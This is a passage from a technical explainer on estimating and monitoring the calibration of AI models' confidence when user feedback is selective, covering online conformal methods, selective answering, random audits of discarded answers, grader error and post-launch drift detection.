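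Yang and colleagues' theorem bounds how far the miss rate can exceed its target, but the bound is loose. One of its terms is the range of the loss function multiplied by 4.15 × √(*K* log *K* / *T*), where *K* is the number of thresholds and *T* is the number of cases. In their main experiment, with 200 thresholds and 50,000 cases, this multiplier is 0.60. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 7 million cases. They suspect that a sharper analysis is possible.

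The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. The researchers compared their algorithm with the method by Ge and colleagues and with one that had full feedback, averaging results over 50 runs. In the image experiment, they set a target miss rate of 15% and changed the scoring function over time. The new algorithm and the one with full feedback both approached the target, but Ge and colleagues' method did not adjust, and its miss rate kept falling.

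In an experiment on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with a target of 10%, the mix of inputs changed after a third of the run. The older method became less reliable, the method with full feedback stayed near the target, and the new method was conservative, giving larger sets. The new method also gave larger sets than the other two on these data when the distribution was fixed, which is a drawback of its protection against change.

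### Letting a language model decline to answer

Of these methods, the one in *A Regret Perspective on Online Selective Generation* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) comes closest to recalibrating an assistant's confidence score. A language model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". The user gives each answer a thumbs up or down, and the method adjusts the threshold to keep the share of wrong answers among those given below a limit α while declining as few questions as possible.

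Their algorithm, ExSUL, also chooses among thresholds as a gambler chooses among slot machines. It assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, λ to a wrong one, and 1 + λα to declining. In an experiment with 30,000 questions and a limit α of 8%, λ was about 13, so the loss for declining was about 2.

One verdict again gives information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.7 and the user marks the answer wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same mistake. If the model declines at that confidence, it would also have declined under every threshold above 0.7. Lee, Jung and Park call this feedback unlocking. It removes a factor of √*K* from the regret bound, where *K* is the number of thresholds. They used 1,000 thresholds, which makes the factor about 32.

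In tests on trivia questions with two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, ExSUL quickly brought the error share below 8%, almost as fast as a method with full feedback. An otherwise similar algorithm without unlocking usually failed to reach that level. In another test, the algorithm without unlocking made many more errors right after the questions switched halfway to a different dataset, but ExSUL did not.

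The formal guarantee is again much weaker than the results. For 30,000 questions and a limit of 8%, it caps the error share at about 19% if the model never declines, and the cap is higher if it does. It also assumes that the sequence of questions is fixed in advance, so it may fail if people adapt their questions to the model's behaviour.

ExSUL needs a verdict on every answer given, which is a bigger obstacle for a real product. In the experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo supplied the verdicts by comparing each answer with a reference. But in the Google coding chat described earlier, users rated only 0.6% of turns.

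### Labels that arrive only sometimes

Other researchers allow some outcomes to go unreported, whether they are hits or misses. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, study robots that learn from a human expert who steps in now and then. If *p*ₜ is the chance that feedback arrives for case *t*, their update for the score threshold *q*ₜ is

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + (γ / *p*ₜ) × (errₜ − α) × obsₜ

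where obsₜ is 1 if feedback arrived and 0 if not. Outcomes with a score up to *q*ₜ go into the set, so a higher threshold gives a larger one. Without feedback the threshold stays where it is. Feedback that had a 10% chance of arriving counts ten times, which is inverse probability weighting applied one case at a time.

In a test on stock prices with only 10% of the labels visible and a coverage target of 90%, the update kept the desired coverage with fairly narrow intervals when the step size was small or medium. With a large step size, the intervals became much wider because each rare label moved the threshold a long way.

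Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, add prior knowledge about the scores to this kind of update. They tested it on locating a device in one of three buildings from radio signals, with feedback chances of 50%, 30% and 10%, and the miss rate approached its target of 10%. Their bound on the average error has a term that divides by the smallest feedback chance, so the bound becomes infinite if the overlap condition fails and some kind of case never gets feedback.

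The chance *p*ₜ may depend on the input and on everything that happened earlier, but labels must still be missing at random, and the operator must know *p*ₜ or estimate it well.

### Discarded answers report nothing

A simple rule from *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows what remains of these guarantees for a log of checked answers. The system gives an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. It raises the threshold by γ(1 − α) after a wrong answer, lowers it by γα after a right one, and leaves it unchanged when it withholds an answer.

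Suppose an assistant uses this rule with a target of 10% errors. At every confidence level, users check 80% of the right answers they see and 40% of the wrong ones, and the operator updates the threshold only when a verdict arrives. The threshold settles where 10% of the *checked* answers are wrong. By the log-odds formula from earlier, with *r* as the checking ratio,

true odds of an error = *r* × α / (1 − α)

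With a ratio of 2, the odds are 2 to 9, so 18% of the answers shown are wrong. The long-run guarantee holds only for the answers that users check. Dividing each update by the overall checking probability doesn't correct this, just as reweighting didn't correct the running example.

An operator who can justify an upper limit on the checking ratio can compensate for unseen mistakes by setting a stricter target. If the ratio is at most 2, aiming for a 5.3% error rate among checked answers keeps the true error rate at or below 10%. This is an online version of the earlier sensitivity analysis, and it depends just as much on the assumed limit.

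Counting every unchecked answer as wrong would require no such limit, since the true error share can't exceed the recorded one. But users in this example leave 20% of right answers unchecked, so even if the assistant were always right, 20% of its answers would be recorded as errors, and the threshold would keep rising until the assistant showed nothing. The method by Ge and colleagues has the same problem. If more than 10% of queries were silent and an operator recorded each of them as a miss, the threshold would never rise and the list would always contain every document.

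Feedback unlocking still works for the verdicts that arrive. If an answer with confidence 0.7 is confirmed as correct, then any threshold up to 0.7 would have let a correct answer through. But these verdicts give no information about the answers that users silently rejected, which are more often wrong.

A related problem in learning theory is called apple tasting, after a sorter who can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it as yes-or-no prediction in which the learner gets feedback only after predicting "yes". An assistant that withholds doubtful answers faces this problem, and can learn more by showing some of them on purpose. Unlike in apple tasting, though, showing an answer doesn't guarantee feedback, because the user may discard it without checking it.

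*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies the setting closest to that of an operator whose discarded answers go unchecked. In each case, the system either outputs a prediction set and gets no feedback, not even on whether the set contains the true label, or requests the true label and outputs no set. The main measure of coverage counts each request as a failure. If the system requests 50 labels in 1,000 cases, and 900 of its 950 sets contain the true label, its coverage is 90%, although about 95% of the sets were right.

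In that setting the system chooses when to ask, so users' judgement doesn't affect which labels it gets. An operator can achieve this too by grading a random 5% of answers, including discarded ones. The chance of feedback is then exactly 0.05 for right and wrong answers alike, as the update by Zhao and colleagues requires. Each graded answer would count 20 times, so the operator would need a small step size to keep the threshold from jumping.

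## How many discarded answers must be audited?

An operator can get the missing information by paying someone to grade a random sample of the discarded answers. Reweighting and imputation failed in the running example because users relied on knowledge missing from the log when they chose which answers to act on. In a random audit, the operator sets the chance that a discarded answer is graded, so that chance is known, above zero, and the same for right and wrong answers.

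Even a small audit can expose a large error. If labels were missing at random, about 75% of the discarded answers would be right, as in the log, but the true figure is 33%. Graders checking a random sample of 20 discarded answers would find about 7 right answers instead of 15.

### Combining the audit with the log

The audit only has to cover the answers that users left unchecked. If users checked a share *c* of all answers, and *a* is the accuracy among those, then

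estimated accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

where *u* is the share of audited answers that are right. With *n* audited answers, the standard error is

(1 − *c*) × √(*u*(1 − *u*) / *n*)

Suppose the operator has 100 of the 360 discarded answers graded, and 33 are right. The estimated accuracy across all 1,000 answers is 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.33 = 0.60, with a standard error of 0.017. If the operator ignored the log and graded 100 answers drawn at random from all 1,000, the standard error would be 0.049. Reaching 0.017 that way would take about eight times as many grades.

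The standard error of 0.017 is for the accuracy of these 1,000 answers, and it is slightly too large because the 100 audited answers are a large share of the 360 discarded. To predict the accuracy of later answers, the operator must also allow for chance differences between batches of 1,000, which raises the standard error to 0.021.

Survey statisticians have long handled missing replies this way. *On Improvement in Estimating Population Parameter(s) Using Auxiliary Information* (2013) uses a technique that Hansen and Hurwitz published in 1946, in which researchers draw a subsample of the people who did not respond and collect data from everyone in that subsample.

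The calculation treats users' labels as correct. If 24 of the 480 logged successes were failures that passed a weak test, the estimate would be 2.4 points too high, which is more than the standard error. Grading more discarded answers would not reveal this error, so graders should also recheck a random sample of the users' labels.

To fit a recalibrator to the combined data, the operator gives each checked answer a weight of 1 and each audited answer a weight of 360 / 100 = 3.6. If the audit covers several confidence levels, each level has its own weight.

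### The cost of a whole calibration curve

Recalibrating a model requires knowing its accuracy at every level of confidence. If users check none of the answers in a confidence bin and 30% of them are right, estimating the bin's accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, requires grading about 320 answers (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05²). Ten such bins would require about 3,200.

Bins with many checked answers need far fewer additional grades. The bin in the running example needs only about 45 for the same margin, because 64% of its answers have already been checked. Most of the grading is therefore needed at low confidence, where users discard nearly every answer.

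Showing that a model is well calibrated takes more labels than measuring its accuracy. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that when the labelled answers are a random sample, the worst-case error in an estimated ECE shrinks only with the cube root of their number. Halving that error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an estimate of accuracy. Wang estimates that a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions can reliably detect calibration errors down to about 0.028 and accuracy differences down to 0.006. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to sample, the error shrinks faster, with the square root of the number of labels. With 2,000 labels chosen this way, the error was below 0.01 for all three language models Wang tested.

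### Spreading the budget

If the goal is the overall accuracy, the best way to divide a fixed number of grades is Neyman allocation, for which *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives the formula. Applied to discarded answers, it becomes

grades for a group ∝ discarded answers in the group × √(*u*(1 − *u*))

For example, suppose users discarded 900 answers at confidence 0.3, of which 10% are right, and 100 at confidence 0.9, of which 50% are right. Out of 200 grades, 169 should go to the low-confidence group and 31 to the high-confidence group. The operator doesn't know *u* in advance, but can estimate it from a small pilot or divide the grades in proportion to the number of discarded answers in each group.

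The simpler rule, dividing the grades in proportion to group size, seems to lose little precision. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 grades, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under the ideal Neyman allocation. Dividing the grades equally gave an error of 4.56 points, because it assigned too many grades to groups with few answers. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only modestly. The method works even if the stated confidence is miscalibrated, because the confidence is used only to sort answers into groups.

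Equal division makes more sense if the operator wants a calibration curve, because every bin then needs its own labels. Auditing only the answers that look doubtful would be a mistake in either case. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes researchers who drew 1,000 job postings at random and read only the 26 that a classifier flagged as remote work. They found nine false alarms but could not have found remote jobs that the classifier missed. On a set of LinkedIn postings, a classifier missed half of the jobs that employers listed as remote.

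Systems that send only doubtful answers to a reviewer can avoid this by adding spot checks. In the earlier invoice example, nobody read answers with a confidence above 2/3. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes routinely reviewing every answer below a confidence threshold and spot-checking a random share γ of the rest. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when routine review finds one. With γ = 5% and a target of letting 10% of errors through, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as far as one found in routine review lowers it.

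Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that go unreviewed approaches the target for any data. The audited answers, weighted by inverse probability, can also be used to recalibrate the model's confidence as they arrive. Recalibrating does not affect the guarantee, and it reduced the number of reviews in most of the experiments.

Each topic needs its own sample if the model's accuracy differs between topics. Wang calculates that checking calibration for a group that makes up 5% of cases takes 20 times as many labels as checking it for the whole population. This applies when the labeled cases are drawn from the whole population. An operator who has logged each answer's topic can sample directly from one topic and label only those answers.

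Audits also go out of date. In Wang's formula, the time an audit stays valid is the tolerated error divided by the rate of drift. If calibration drifts by 1 point a month and the operator tolerates an error of 5 points, the audit stays valid for five months.

Very recent answers cause a different problem because some verdicts take longer to arrive than others. In one test in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), positive cases took 60 time steps to confirm and negative ones took 5. A model's recall (the share of positive cases it detects) was 0.859 among the confirmed cases, but its true recall was 0.711. An operator can set a fixed cut-off, such as 14 days after each answer, and draw the audit from the answers that users have not checked by then. The combined estimate works for any cut-off, provided the log and the audit use the same one.

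### Many topics with few grades each

An operator with hundreds of topics can't afford 320 grades for every bin of every topic, but topics can share information. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, study *m* groups with *n* randomly drawn labels each. In their main example, a group consists of the cases to which a developer applies one yes-or-no question. Each group has its own correct recalibration curve, which never falls as raw confidence rises, and all the curves lie near a common shape. Ignoring constant factors, the lowest worst-case squared error that any method can achieve, averaged over groups, is

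(*mn*)^(−2/3) + min(τ², 1/*n*) + min(τ², *V*², (*V*/*n*)^(2/3))

Here τ is the largest distance between a group's curve and the common shape, and *V* limits how much that distance varies with confidence. The term (*mn*)^(−2/3) is the error from estimating the common shape, which uses all the labels. The other two terms are the error from estimating each group's differences from that shape, which uses only the group's own *n* labels. If every group differs from the common shape by an amount that doesn't change with confidence, *V* is zero and the last term disappears.

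Li and Yang give the example of 300 groups with 16 labels each. A curve fitted to one group's labels alone could have a squared error of about 0.16, or 40 percentage points after taking the square root. Pooling all the groups could bring the error in their common shape down to about 6 points, and estimating each group's constant shift would add an error of up to 25 points. These are only orders of magnitude, but 16 grades per topic are probably too few to fit a separate curve for each one.

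Li and Yang recommend fitting one isotonic curve to all the labels and then adding a limited correction for each group. The operator should choose the limit once for all groups, using held-out labels. In simulations, choosing a method separately for each group led to errors up to 14.6 times those of the best fixed method, while choosing one method for all groups kept errors within 1.4 times. If groups differ by less than about 1/√*n*, which is 25 percentage points with 16 labels, ignoring the differences works about as well as correcting them.

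With only one label per topic, adding more topics cannot show how accuracy varies between them. If half of all the labels are "right", the model might be 50% accurate on every topic, or always right on half the topics and always wrong on the rest. This uncertainty shrinks quickly as labels per topic increase. With ten per topic, it adds less than 0.001 to the average squared error, provided there are enough topics to show how the labels are distributed.

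The results are for the average group, so a few topics could still have badly wrong curves. They also assume that raw confidence has the same distribution in every group and that the labels within each group are a random sample. An audit can ensure random sampling, but a feedback log cannot.

### Withholding alerts in a hospital

Graders can't label an outcome that never occurred, such as the result of a blood test that no doctor ordered. Corbin and colleagues studied this problem with patient records from Stanford. They trained models to predict whether three common laboratory tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium) would come back abnormal. Their proposed system would show doctors an alert advising against a test when the model was nearly certain of its result.

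Corbin and colleagues simulated the alerts on 10,000 results from 2020 for each test, hiding those that an alert would have prevented. The hidden results were the easiest to predict, so the models' AUROC on the remaining ones appeared up to 20% lower than it really was. They warn that a hospital might scrap a useful model for this reason.

Their remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of alerts, each result from a withheld alert counts 20 times, and results outside the alert range count once. On average, these weighted estimates matched the true AUROC at every alert threshold and withholding rate they tried. But withholding fewer alerts made the weights larger, so the estimates varied more.

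Corbin and colleagues do not use results from tests that doctors order despite an alert, because the reasons for overriding it may not be in the record.

### Grading offline or changing what users see

For most AI answers, the operator can either grade answers offline or change the display. Offline grading doesn't affect users, and it covers answers that no user would act on, but the grader may not have the private code or documents needed to judge an answer. Changing the display uses what users know about the result, but it produces labels only if they respond.

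A live trial at UCLA Health shows how strongly an alert can affect which labels exist. In *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a warning against repeating a blood-sugar test within 30 days. When a doctor began such an order, the software randomly assigned the patient to have the warning shown or withheld. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients with the warning (10%) and 104 for the 161 without it (65%).

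About a third of the patients had no signed order even when the software withheld the alert. In calculating their weights, Corbin and colleagues assume that every test goes ahead if no alert appears. If doctors drop some orders for their own reasons, the remaining results are still a selected sample. Similarly, an assistant's users would still discard some answers if the operator hid low confidence scores.

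UCLA's ethics board decided that the trial was not research involving human subjects and did not need its approval. The researchers didn't tell doctors or patients about the trial. The board's decision concerned a reminder about a test that is seldom useful so soon, and it doesn't settle whether an operator may show people a confidence it believes to be wrong. The experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues showed that a wrong confidence makes people's decisions less accurate. Less accurate decisions about a drug's dose could cause serious harm.

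Hiding the confidence from a random group of users is easier to defend than changing it, because nobody sees a false number. The software can still record the confidence it would have shown. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* used silent alerts of this kind for its control group. An operator could also vary the number only within the range consistent with the evidence, and tell users about it. But if the aim is just to find out how often discarded answers are right, offline grading does that without any of these risks.

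### Mistaken graders and ungradable answers

Suppose graders pass 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the discarded answers in the running example, they would pass 38% instead of the true 33%, and the combined estimate would be 0.62 instead of 0.60. The error is small because discarded answers are only 36% of the total. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges, corrects it:

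true share right = (share passed − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

Here the correction gives (0.383 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.33. With 100 grades, it raises the standard error of the combined estimate from 0.017 to 0.021, even if the operator knows both pass rates exactly. In practice, experts would have to regrade some answers to estimate those rates. This regrading is more important when the grader is an AI judge. Choi and colleagues found that measuring a judge's error rates would have taken fewer human labels than grading directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model.

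Several graders per answer can help, but only if they make different mistakes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses three annotators in its synthetic tests, and their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. But human graders might all believe the same fluent but false answer.

A majority vote also distorts the result when experts really disagree. If 60% of experts would accept an answer, a vote among many of them records it as right. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that recalibrators fitted to such votes do not match the actual spread of opinion. Fitting to one verdict per answer, each from a randomly chosen annotator, gave an ECE within 0.6 percentage points of fitting to every annotator's verdict. For disputed questions, then, money is better spent on 300 answers with one grader each than on 100 answers with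 three.

Some answers can't be graded, perhaps because they depend on a file that no longer exists or because the user has not agreed to let anyone read them. Suppose 20 of the 100 audited answers can't be graded, and 27 of the other 80 are right. Then between 27% and 47% of the discarded answers are right, and the overall accuracy is between 0.58 and 0.65. Without an audit, the range would be 0.48 to 0.84, which is five times as wide. Replacing the 20 answers with ones that are easier to grade would hide the remaining uncertainty, because it assumes that ungradable answers are right as often as the rest.

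### Monitoring after launch

After recalibrating a model, an operator still needs to notice when its confidence becomes inaccurate again. Feng and colleagues compare ways to detect this in a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk, so the prediction can change the outcome.

They consider three standards that the model might have to meet:

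- Its positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average.
- They are right often enough in each of several chosen subgroups.
- Its probabilities are not overconfident for any subgroup, beyond a small tolerance δ.

For each standard they use a CUSUM chart, which adds up the model's errors over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. For confidences above one half, the chart for overconfidence tracks

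largest value, over all starting points, of the sum of (confidence − outcome − δ) since then

Trying every starting point means that a long period of good performance can't hide a recent decline.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change in patients' risk in 12 settings. A chart that did not adjust for the doctors' reactions was sometimes the fastest to detect the change and sometimes among the slowest. Among the charts that did adjust for them, the chart for detecting overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Assigning treatments at random sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received the treatment doctors seldom chose.

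The charts that do not rely on random assignment assume that doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information. Users of an assistant break this assumption. If the accuracy of answers at a displayed confidence of 0.6 fell to 0.5 while the checking ratio stayed at 2, 67% of the checked answers would still be right. A chart based on the log would show no overconfidence, so it should also use audited answers, weighted as described above.

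An audit repeated every month also shows whether the checking ratio has changed. In this invented example, the model gives 1,000 answers a month at raw confidence 0.6:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 640 | 780 | 600 |
| Share right among checked | 75% | 69% | 75% |
| Share right among audited discarded answers | 33% | 27% | 12.5% |
| Combined accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
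| Checking ratio | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

In February, accuracy in the log falls only because users have become readier to act on the model's answers. In March, the model is 10 points less accurate, but accuracy in the log returns to January's level because users are catching more of its mistakes. With 100 audited answers a month, the drop in the model's accuracy from January to March is more than three standard errors, even allowing for chance differences between batches.

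The checking ratios follow from the log-odds formula given earlier. With 100 grades, the 95% interval for January's ratio of 2 is about 1.7 to 2.3. Figures derived from accuracy can have wide margins even when the margin for accuracy is narrow.

Lawyers who search large document collections face this problem too, and they estimate how much relevant material they have missed by grading a random sample of the documents they did not review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Suppose the lawyers have found 1,000 relevant documents, 100,000 remain unread, and 24 of the 2,399 sampled are relevant. They have missed between about 600 and 1,400 relevant documents, so they have found between 42% and 63% of the total. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that such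 samples may identify a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

To use Feng and colleagues' weighted charts, a hospital must spend a period after launch learning how doctors respond to the model, then watch for changes in that response. An operator could similarly audit more answers in the first weeks after each change to the displayed confidence, when users' habits are most likely to shift, and fewer once the checking ratio has settled.
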